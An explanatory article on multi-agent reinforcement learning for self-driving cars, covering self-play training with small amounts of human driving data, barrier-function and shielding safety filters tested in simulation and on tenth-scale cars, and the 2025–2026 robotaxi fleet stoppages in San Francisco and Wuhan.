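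The policy learned some useful behaviors without a specific reward for them. In 128 tests that started the car in the wrong lane for its turn, it failed to change lanes in time only once. But Sisask and colleagues consider the collision rates too high for real traffic. Their simulator also shows the policy everything around the car without error, including objects behind walls, so they plan to add blind spots and detection errors before using a real car.

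### Conventions that people do not share

The cars never collided in the yield-line encounters because both followed the same unwritten rule. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first, and the policy would have to detect this in time and replan.

Nothing in self-play favors the human rule. Suppose the two cars reach the bridge a moment apart, and the policy learned in self-play is that the northern car goes first. Copies of this policy earn 10 and 9 every time and never crash. People, however, let whoever arrives first go first. If a learned car is equally likely to come from either end and equally likely to arrive first or second, the two rules agree in half of its meetings with people. In a quarter both drivers wait, and in the remaining quarter both go and would crash unless one of them reacted.

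In a two-player game such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least its expected result against any opponent. Driving has no such guarantee, because most of the benefit comes from choosing the same equilibrium as the other driver. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

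Gigaflow handles this with rewards for following lanes and obeying lights, and with a wide range of simulated drivers. That works for rules a designer can write down. Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way for a program to decide whether a car yielded properly, so they can't easily reward proper yielding. Recordings of human driving are another source of such rules.

### Half an hour of human driving

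Cornelisse and colleagues tested how much human driving self-play needs. They first fitted a network to between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recorded driving, so that it predicted the human driver's next action from the surrounding scene. They froze this network, called the anchor, and then trained a new policy by self-play with PPO. The reward was simple: 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. During training the policy also paid a penalty for differing from the anchor, so the quantity to minimise was

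L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ × average of D_KL( τ(· | o) ‖ π_θ(· | o) )

Here π_θ is the policy, τ is the anchor, o is an observation and λ, which was 0.075, sets the strength of the penalty. The average covers situations that the policy itself gets into, including ones that never occurred in the recordings. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a | o) × ln( τ(a | o) / π(a | o) ), summed over the actions a

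Suppose the anchor brakes 90% of the time at some junction and accelerates 10% of the time. A policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.37, while one that brakes only 1% of the time has a divergence of 3.8. The penalty is mild until the policy's probability of taking the usual human action gets close to zero, where it becomes steep. The policy can still depart from human habits where the reward justifies it.

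This freedom matters because the anchors drove poorly. The anchor fitted to 30 minutes of data completed only 37% of test scenes without an incident, while the policy trained using that anchor completed 97%.

The team tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second recordings of real traffic. In one test, copies of the policy controlled all road users. In the other, the policy controlled one car while all other road users followed their recorded movements. A collision counted as the policy's fault if its car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

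| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | Collisions with replayed traffic | At-fault collisions with replayed traffic | Left the road in replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The policy trained without human data collided almost three times as often in replayed traffic as among copies of itself. Adding 30 minutes to 3 hours of human data cut at-fault collisions by about two thirds. Those collisions were also less violent, with the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph falling from 23% to 2%. The policy trained without human data rushed its trips, finishing them in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the version with the penalty.

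The benefit was smaller for driving as a whole. Cars left the road about twice as often with the penalty, and the share of trips completed without any incident rose only from 96.7% with no human data to 96.8% with 30 minutes of it. The 30 minutes includes only the demonstrations; training also used road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. With only ten scenes, the at-fault rate was 14%.

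Replayed traffic cannot react to the policy being tested, which biases the test in two directions. A replayed car will drive into the back of a policy that slows down, so the count of at-fault collisions is fairer than the total. But the recorded drivers had already reacted to the human whom the policy replaces. If that person waited at a junction while another driver went ahead, the replayed car will go ahead every time. The road will be clear for a policy that matches the human's timing, but a policy with different timing may hit a car whose real driver would have stopped.

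A second experiment supports this concern. Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths and ran them with replayed traffic and, separately, with simple rule-based cars that brake for whatever is ahead. In replayed traffic, 30 minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6%. With the rule-based cars, the same amount of data cut them less, from 3.8% to 2.8%. With three hours of data the rate was 3.6%, and the difference from 3.8% is within the margin of error.

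Policies can also specialize in replayed traffic. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy alone against recordings, its at-fault rate on new recordings was 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than that of any self-play policy. Its collision rate when driving among copies of itself was 0.8% to 1.2%. A low at-fault rate against recordings therefore can't establish that a fleet of such cars would be safe, and the researchers leave open how well either test predicts behaviour on the road.

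### Camera images and procedural maps

All these policies receive the exact positions of other road users, which no real car has. Several projects in 2026 addressed this by rendering simple images of the simulated world quickly enough for self-play.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to drive from simple drawings that show vehicles as boxes, lane lines as strips and traffic lights as small spheres. A small teacher policy first learns from exact positions, much as in Gigaflow. A larger student network then drives every car from the drawings, and the teacher supplies the path it would have taken from each position the student reaches. Finally, the team pairs real camera images with drawings of the same scenes and retrains only the part of the student that interprets images, not the part that plans the route.

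In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from recorded streets, the self-play policy scored 38.5, against 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate people. In the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the imitation policy scored higher, at 32.5 against 21.6. It tended to drive fast and so escaped, while the self-play policy gave way and often got stuck. The self-play policy's collisions were gentler, at an average of 1.95 metres per second against 5.27.

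In a comparison using a simpler version of the network, copying the teacher's driving scored 18.6, letting one student drive and correcting it scored 30.1, and letting students drive every car scored 33.2. Most of the gain therefore came from practice in recovering from mistakes, and having students drive the other cars too added about three points.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), of the company Applied Intuition, teach driving and vision separately in *TerraTransfer*. They train a policy over 2.4 billion simulated kilometres, freeze the part that chooses actions, and then train an image network to supply it with equivalent inputs. This used 1.83 million pairs of images and scene descriptions, but no recorded human trajectories as training targets. In HUGSIM, the combined policy matched or beat earlier camera-based methods.

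However, a teacher with perfect information can set a bad example by reacting to things the student cannot see. If it brakes for a cyclist hidden behind a truck, a student that sees only the truck cannot tell when to brake. In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) therefore drop the teacher and train a policy by self-play directly on simple images, over about 35 million kilometres of driving. The policy learned to slow down where buildings or vehicles block its view and to speed up once the road is clear. It drove nearly as well as a version given exact positions. The researchers have yet to match the simple images to real camera images, and the simple images also leave out debris, weather and lighting.

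The choice of scenes also limits what a policy can learn. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), also at Applied Intuition, criticise Gigaflow for using only a few synthetic maps and leaving out roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. Their simulator randomly generates such hazards on real road maps, so one map yields an almost unlimited number of scenes. Some of the other road users follow scripts, so the policy doesn't train only with copies of itself. The policy, trained without human demonstrations, led on both the standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, a set of rarer and more interactive scenes. It also drove on the left in cities where people do, without separate training for it. Lane directions on a map can show which side to drive on, but the map doesn't show when a human driver will give way.

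### Evidence from real vehicles

All the results above come from simulation or recorded data, so they are not evidence that a self-play policy can drive a real car. Rowe and colleagues write that earlier self-play policies have shown promising transfer to real-world driving, but cite no test to support this. Xiong and colleagues say that self-play has remained largely confined to traffic simulation.

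A policy can fail even when it is only moved from one simulator to another. Sisask and colleagues found that their policy made no meaningful progress in CARLA until they varied each training car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%. The policy was not given these variations as input.

The closest link to a real vehicle is *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, a post by the company PlusAI about its driving system for heavy trucks. PlusAI uses self-play agents to create difficult traffic, for example by ordering 60% of them to change lanes at once, and trains its system on the results. The system also learns from more than 7 million miles of human driving. PlusAI claims that the system's safety is moving beyond human capability, but the post gives no road measurements, such as distance driven or how often a person had to take over.

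It would be hard to credit self-play with a truck's good record in any case, because the learned policy alone does not determine the truck's path. The planner proposes several paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions and other basic constraints before the truck follows one. Judging the policy itself would also require PlusAI to report how often the safety layer rejects the proposed paths.

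## Safety filters on learned policies, tested on small cars

PlusAI's safety layer is one kind of safety filter, a run-time component that checks a policy's proposed action and changes it if the action could lead to an unsafe state. The masks on the Tennessee signs do a similar job, but a sign has only five possible speeds. A car has a continuous range of speeds and steering angles, so researchers often use a control barrier function instead. The function measures how far the car is from danger, and the filter calculates the smallest change to the action that keeps the car safe. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) put such a filter on tenth-scale cars that exchange messages and drive with a policy trained by MARL. They call the system RSR-RSMARL.

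### The barrier condition

Let h be the safety margin, which is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For a car that follows another, h can be the gap between them minus the smallest acceptable gap. The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −kh

where k is a positive number that the designer chooses. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. To see why h never becomes negative, multiply it by e^(kt) and take the rate of change:

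d/dt ( e^(kt) h ) = e^(kt) ( dh/dt + kh )

The condition makes the right-hand side zero or more, so e^(kt) h never falls below its starting value h(0). Therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−kt)

and the right-hand side approaches zero without reaching it. At every step, the filter looks for the control u that is closest to the policy's proposal u_ref and still meets the condition. It minimises |u − u_ref|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −kh and to the car's limits on speed and acceleration.

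Suppose a car is 15 metres behind another, must stay at least 5 metres away and can set its speed directly. The lead car is travelling at 8 metres per second, and k is 0.5 per second. The margin is 10 metres and changes at a rate of 8 − v, where v is the follower's speed. The condition is 8 − v ≥ −0.5 × 10, so the follower may drive at no more than 13 metres per second. If the policy proposes 16, the filter cuts it to 13, but a proposal of 12 passes unchanged. When the gap has shrunk to 7 metres, the limit is 9, and the follower gradually settles to the lead car's speed.

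This works only if the follower has the lead car's current speed. Suppose the lead car is braking at 6 metres per second squared and its reported speed of 8 metres per second is half a second old. The car has now slowed to 5 metres per second, so with the gap still at 15 metres, the follower's true limit is 10 metres per second. The filter still allows 13. The designer could correct for this by raising the minimum gap from 5 to 11 metres, which gives a limit of 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 10. But the follower would then keep the extra 6 metres even behind cars that are not braking.

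### The tenth-scale cars

Smith and colleagues trained their policy in the CARLA simulator, using PPO and centralised training with decentralised execution. Each car chose among actions such as keeping its lane, changing lanes, accelerating, braking and making an emergency stop. The filter was active during training, and a car earned a small reward whenever the filter left its choice unchanged. To prepare the policy for wrong observations, the team trained an extra network to estimate the return under worst-case observation errors. The simulator also delayed messages from other cars by a fixed number of steps or by a random number from zero to five, and the filter used larger margins to allow for these delays.

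The team then ran the policy on the real cars without further training. Each car had a laser scanner, a depth camera, a motion sensor and a small computer that ran the policy and the filter ten times a second. The cars exchanged their positions and speeds over Wi-Fi, with a measured delay of 10 to 20 milliseconds. The gap between messages probably mattered more than this delay, because a car's information about its neighbour could be 0.1 or 0.2 seconds old before the next message arrived. The paper gives the rate as ten messages a second in one place and five in another.

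The cars drove on a miniature three-lane highway and a two-lane oval, with up to two obstacles. The table compares the full system with versions that lack one or more of its parts. In simulation, the first version had random delays and the others had a fixed delay of two steps.

| Version | Collisions on hardware with 0, 1 and 2 obstacles | Collisions in 50 simulated episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, trained with random delays | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
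| Full system, trained with a fixed delay | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Filter, but no delays in training | 0, 1, 2 | 15 |
| Delays in training, but no filter | 1, 2, 3 | 42 |
| Random noise in observations instead of delays | 2, 3, 5 | 10 |
| Full system without messages | 0, 1, 1 | not reported |

The simulated results are more informative. Removing the filter raised the number of collisions from 2 to 42, and leaving delays out of training raised it to 15. The filter therefore mattered most, but it could not make up for a policy trained without delayed messages. The full system's two collisions show that the filter's mathematical guarantee did not hold under all the simulated conditions. Even the version with no collisions could have a true collision rate of almost 6% per episode, because a system with that rate would complete 50 episodes without a collision about one time in 20.

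The hardware results are harder to interpret because the paper does not state how many runs each number covers. The collision counts are also the same on both tracks for every version and every number of obstacles, which would be a surprising coincidence if the trials were separate. The version without the filter took longer than the full system in every setting, so the filter did not slow the cars down overall.

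Across the hardware trials, the filter changed the policy's action in 14.2% of steps, or more than once a second for each car. Many of these interventions happened when a car approached another quickly while messages were arriving late, or when the car in front braked before its neighbours received the message, as in the example above. Letting the cars exchange messages reduced the intervention rate from 18.7% to 11.4%.

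Small cars make this kind of test cheap, but delay affects them less than it affects full-size cars. The training reward favoured a speed of 1 metre per second, at which a car moves 2 centimetres in 20 milliseconds. Smith and colleagues put the delay on full-scale vehicle networks at 50 to 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 1.5 to 6 metres.

### Limiting the average cost

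Constrained MARL tries to make the policy itself safe. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, give each agent a cost C alongside the shared reward. Training then maximises the expected return subject to

E[ C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … ] ≤ c

where E is the average over everything that might happen and c is a limit set by the designer. Suppose a crash on the one-lane bridge costs 1 and c is 0.01. Leaving the discount aside, a policy that crashes once in 100 meetings meets the constraint, even though the actions that cause that crash are plainly unsafe. Setting c to zero would forbid crashes in principle, but training estimates the cost from samples and cannot distinguish a rate of zero from a very low one.

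Gu and colleagues propose two algorithms. MACPO updates one agent at a time and looks for small changes that keep the estimated cost within the limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight while the cost is above the limit. They prove that an idealised method satisfies the constraints after every update. The practical algorithms only approximate this method, and they acknowledge that an update can break the limit and need correcting. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee hard safety constraints.

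Both algorithms kept costs close to zero in simulation, while methods without constraints often incurred large ones. But the agents in these tests controlled different body parts of jointed robots, so the results are little evidence of how the algorithms would perform on separate vehicles with delayed messages. Constrained training has the advantage of needing no model of how the vehicle moves. It could be used alongside a filter, which would then have fewer bad actions to correct.

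### Switching to a backup controller

The following car in the example could change its speed instantly, but a real car takes time to brake. Suppose k is 2 per second and a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 14 metres per second. The barrier condition allows this speed until the margin is down to 7 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs more than 16 metres to stop, so by the time the filter acts, no available action can prevent the crash.

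Multi-agent model predictive shielding avoids this by checking that every robot can still stop. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, describe the following procedure:

1. Simulate one step in which every robot follows its learned policy.
2. From the resulting state, simulate every robot braking to a standstill.
3. If a robot would hit something before it stops, switch that robot to its backup controller, which brakes, and repeat the check.
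4. When every robot can stop safely, carry out the actions.

If the check still fails and there is no further robot to single out, all the robots brake. The check must be repeated because one robot's braking can endanger another. In the paper's example, the middle robot of three has to brake for an obstacle, and the robot on its right would then hit the middle one. After the second check, the right-hand robot brakes too, while the left-hand one continues. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the robots move and on starting from a state in which all of them can stop.

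A backup controller can be abrupt, since a robot either follows its policy or brakes fully. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, combine the braking check with a barrier function. Their margin is the smallest clearance that would occur if every vehicle started braking to a standstill now. If the vehicles start from a safe state, full braking always meets the resulting condition, so the filter always has a permitted action. It can usually choose a milder one than full braking. Computing every state from which a crash is avoidable, as reach-set checks do, would restrict the vehicles least, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

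Xu and colleagues tested the filters in simulation on policies they had deliberately left poorly trained. They ran each filter 60 times for one minute, with up to 16 cars driving on maps of a roundabout and a junction in Aachen, Germany.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps | Cars reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | 0.87 |
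| Barrier function, next step only | 0.61 | – | 0.91 |
| Best other next-step filter | 0.25 | – | 1.12 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Barrier function with braking check | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Looking ahead to a standstill eliminated the remaining collisions. The choice between the last two filters had much less effect on traffic flow, even though cars switched to full braking twenty times as often with one as with the other, which passengers would notice.

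These results assume that messages arrive reliably and without delay, so a speed value that is half a second old, as in the earlier example, would undermine this guarantee too. Xu and colleagues have not yet tested their filter on hardware. The tenth-scale cars did face real delays, but they used a filter with a weaker guarantee.

### Who has to give way

When two robots both have filters, each filter's calculation needs an assumption about how the other robot will move. Suppose the robots approach head-on, 15 metres apart, with the same 5-metre minimum and k of 0.5 per second. Their combined speed may be at most 5 metres per second. If each filter treats the other robot as stationary, it allows its own robot the full 5, and the two close at a dangerous 10 metres per second, twice the limit. If each filter instead treats the other robot as approaching at a constant 5 metres per second, both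 robots stop immediately, which is overcautious because they still have 10 metres to spare. Splitting the limit equally allows each robot 2.5 metres per second.

An equal split wastes part of the allowance when one car follows another, because the lead car is driving away and doesn't need its half. Xu and colleagues therefore give the larger share to the car that has the other in front of it. With their settings, a car 15 metres behind another, measured between their centres, gets about 81% of the allowance. Each car works out the same shares from the positions and routes that all of them broadcast, so they don't need to negotiate. The separate filters are also fast, averaging 8 milliseconds with 50 cars, whereas a central filter for all the cars took longer than the available 0.1 seconds once there were 20.

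The cars' geometry also affects whether a division of the allowance is safe. When Xu and colleagues split it equally between turning, rectangular cars, 4 of 60 runs reached a state in which braking was no longer certain to keep the cars apart, although none collided. Smith and colleagues' filter treats neighbouring cars as moving obstacles and does not divide responsibility.

### Deadlock

Even a correct split can leave robots stuck. In the head-on example, the two robots slow down as they approach and stop 5 metres apart, facing each other, because each robot's own filter keeps it from moving. The corridor robots jammed in the same way.

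Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, prevent deadlock where corridors cross. They define a deadlock as a state in which every robot is stationary, none is accelerating and none has cleared the crossing. A central controller weighs each robot's preferred acceleration against a table of who should yield to whom. The table biases the controller towards accelerating the favoured robot more than the others. If one robot has precedence over all the rest, and every stationary robot's preferred acceleration is positive, the favoured robot always receives a positive acceleration at a standstill, so the robots cannot all stay stopped.

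This resembles the agreed order for the cars on the bridge, but here the order can change. In a simulation with two robots, the robot with priority broke down 10 metres before the centre of the crossing, and the other went first. But if a robot breaks down inside the crossing, the other waits at the edge. An order of precedence also would not help two robots that meet head-on in the same corridor, where one has to reverse.

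*A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that deadlock becomes exponentially harder to analyse as robots are added, and that no existing algorithm avoids it in general. Methods that only change robots' speeds along fixed paths have worked with a few robots, but they cannot guarantee that every robot in a large group will reach its destination.

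### Training the policy with its filter

A policy that relies on its filter may keep proposing bad actions. One remedy is to include the barrier function in the reward so that the policy learns to respect it. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) reports that this worked better at a simulated four-way junction than two hand-designed rewards and needed less tuning. The benefit depends on how far ahead the function predicts. In the Aachen simulations, policies trained with a next-step barrier reward collided 0.71 times per kilometre without a filter, compared with 0.86 for a simple time-to-collision penalty. With the braking check in the reward, the rate was 0.05. This rate rose to 0.59 on a map not used in training, so better training did not remove the need for a filter.

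Xu and colleagues then continued training the poor policies with the filter on, and penalised each policy in proportion to how much the filter changed its actions. No car collided during this training, whereas cars trained with the time-to-collision penalty and no filter collided 2.29 times per kilometre. Afterwards, the policies collided 0.04 times per kilometre with the filter off, down from 0.89. When the filter was on, it changed 6.1% of their actions, down from 13.7%.

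The team also replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers at the roundabout with these policies and their filters. The cars covered 115 kilometres without a collision, and the median trip took 14% less time, mostly because cars entered the roundabout sooner. People had a 50% chance of pulling out when the next circulating car was 3.9 seconds away. The policies had the same chance at 1.4 seconds. The filter checks only whether the cars can avoid each other and has no rule about right of way, so a car already on the roundabout sometimes had to brake for one that was entering. The braking car also had a filter and knew the entering car's route, unlike a car driven by a person.

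## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together: San Francisco and Wuhan

The filters that kept small and simulated cars apart rely on braking when nothing else is safe. Robotaxis have a similar fallback: a car that is unsure how to proceed generally stops and asks a person for advice. This fallback failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when hundreds of cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, needed advice on the same evening. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Waymo blames a backlog of requests for help, and the Wuhan police blamed a system failure. No public evidence links either outage to multi-agent training, but both show that many cars running the same controller in one city can stop together, however that controller was trained.

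### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first detailed explanation of the incident. But a car could send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked during smaller outages.

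Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for help rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions until an assistant replied. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back to depots more quickly.

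Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company at first withheld the figures as trade secrets. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, which is almost twice the number of cars.

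More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, but in at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve it. The 96% figure doesn't measure how long the stops lasted or what they blocked, so it would include a car that held up a fire engine for half an hour and then drove away. At a hearing held by city supervisors on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

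The city's own records fill in some of the consequences. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved several vehicles. The fire department recorded three cases in which a Waymo car interfered with its work:

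- The first crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other units.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a unit on its way to another fire. Waymo had received a message to avoid the area at 5:32 pm, but at 5:53 a dispatcher who wanted the car removed was still on hold.

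The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog cannot explain every obstruction. SFMTA acknowledges that its records are incomplete and that the robotaxis' effects are hard to separate from the power cut's. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. That day the city's 911 operators were also handling about 40% more calls than usual. There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response.

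Outside experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo later blamed its own procedures, which makes its explanation more credible than most corporate accounts, since a failed phone network would have been an easier excuse. Gaps in the network may still have made the problem worse.

### How a backlog forms

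Outsiders can't reconstruct the backlog exactly, because no robotaxi company has disclosed how often its cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office asked refused to give the figure. The following invented example shows how a backlog can form.

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 40 assistants, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The assistants can handle 2,400 requests an hour. On a normal day each car sends a request about once every two hours, so the fleet sends about 400 an hour. That is a sixth of what the assistants can handle, so hardly any car waits.

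During a power cut, each car needs help after every six minutes of driving, and getting an answer takes one minute. If no car had to wait for an assistant, the fleet of 800 would send more than 6,800 requests an hour. The assistants can still answer only 2,400 an hour, or 40 a minute, so each car gets one answer every 20 minutes. It drives for six of those minutes and stands still for the other 14.

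In general, let N be the number of cars, c the number of assistants, s the minutes per answer and D the minutes a car drives between requests. If requests arrive evenly, the time from one answer to the next is

cycle = D + s or N × s / c, whichever is longer

and the share of the fleet standing still is (cycle − D) / cycle.

| Driving time between requests | Full cycle | Time stopped per cycle | Cars stopped at any moment |
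|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 121 minutes | 1 minute | 7 |
| 24 minutes | 25 minutes | 1 minute | 32 |
| 19 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 40 |
| 12 minutes | 20 minutes | 8 minutes | 320 |
| 6 minutes | 20 minutes | 14 minutes | 560 |

Queues form with little warning. The wait does not grow as the rate rises from one request every two hours to one every 19 minutes, but a further rise to one every 12 minutes stops 280 more cars. In practice, requests bunch together, so queues would start to form somewhat earlier.

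With six minutes between requests, 240 of the 800 cars are moving at any moment. A fleet of 280 cars would also keep 240 moving while the same 40 assistants answered the other 40. The operator could therefore take 520 cars off the road without reducing the total amount of driving.

Congestion can make the backlog worse. If the junctions become so confusing that assistants take a minute and a half to answer, the cycle grows to 30 minutes and 640 cars stand still. Stopped robotaxis also block one another, as Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. If assistants answer in order of arrival, they may advise a car that can't move because the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer.

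Waymo's own figures do not clearly show that its assistants were overloaded. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars in several cities. Waymo writes in a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that an answer takes seconds on average. If that means 15 seconds, 70 assistants could answer 280 requests a minute, enough for all 829 cars to ask every three minutes. Perhaps the dark junctions took much longer to assess, or only some of the assistants could take these requests, since Waymo certifies them for particular tasks. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, raises another possibility: poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

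### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

In Wuhan, police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. The cause was still under investigation the next day, Reuters reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

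The most detailed account comes from Lu Guanggu, a passenger interviewed in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). Lu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road. Customer service did not answer, and an automated voice in the car mentioned a "network issue" only after about 30 minutes. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and a 20-minute trip took almost two hours.

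This suggests that the car could still steer and drive, at least by the time it moved. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thinks the link between the cars and Baidu's servers probably failed, not the driving software. That would fit the automated message and explain why so many cars stopped at once. This is still an outsider's inference, because Baidu had not commented when Wang's article appeared. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) gives no more specific cause five weeks later.

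If Zhu is right, the two outages had nearly opposite causes. Waymo's cars could reach the company but had to wait for a person, while Baidu's cars lost contact with a computer system and should have been able to pull over without it.

### A traffic jam and a recall

San Francisco had another robotaxi stranding on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the city for the holiday fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, near the closed Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that many people there lost phone service. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some cars ran out of battery in the jam and took hours to clear. Mayor Daniel Lurie later wrote to the state that the manual overrides meant for emergency workers had reportedly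 not worked as designed.

Waymo blamed extreme congestion, which also trapped human drivers, so this event is weaker evidence of a fault in the fleet than the December outage. But it shows another way cars can fail together, because cars stuck in the same jam for the same hours tend to run low on charge at about the same time. A car with an empty battery can't act on an assistant's advice.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after several failed to stop at ramp closures and drove into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). The recall covered thousands of cars because any of them might do the same at another closed ramp.

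### From a safe car to a safe fleet

It is tempting to reason that if each vehicle is safe, the fleet is safe. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Each car, considered alone, poses an acceptable risk.
2. Cars get into difficulty independently, so only a few need help at the same time.
3. A person is free to help whenever a car needs it.
4. A car that stops and waits does little harm.

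The recall casts doubt on the claim that each car is safe alone, since even a robotaxi operating alone should not drive into a construction site. The strandings cast doubt on the other premises, and would do so even if no car had ever crashed.

| Event | Independence | Spare human help | Harmless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, December | One power cut darkened junctions across the area | Requests outran the assistants, and a hotline caller waited 53 minutes | Cars delayed an ambulance, firefighters and buses |
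| Wuhan, March | At least 100 cars stopped on one evening | One passenger waited half an hour for an automated message | Cars stood in fast traffic, and some were hit from behind |
| San Francisco, July | One jam trapped dozens of cars | Clearing the cars took hours | Cars with empty batteries prolonged the jam |

Averages don't show such common-cause failures. If every car is stuck 1% of the time, the fleet's total stuck hours are the same whether the cars stop separately or all at once, but only stopping all at once can close a city's streets.

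A power cut undermines all three premises at once. It makes many cars request help, which uses up the assistants, and it puts more ambulances and fire engines on streets where a stopped car does the most harm. The fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day. In theory, any one of the premises could make up for the other two. If stops were harmless, a backlog would only annoy passengers, and with enough spare assistants, the stops would be short. But a safety case that treats the premises as separate layers of protection would overstate the protection they give, because a power cut weakens them together.

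The confirmation check is an example of how the reasoning goes wrong. It is cautious for one car to wait a few seconds for confirmation at a dark junction, but when hundreds of cars did so, the waits helped block the streets.

### Should a stop in the road count as safe?

Smith has argued for four years that the minimal risk condition needs minimum requirements for where and how a car may stop. The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that divides driving automation into levels. A level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system can depend on a person to take over. Without minimum requirements, a company can count a stop in the middle of a traffic lane as a minimal risk condition.

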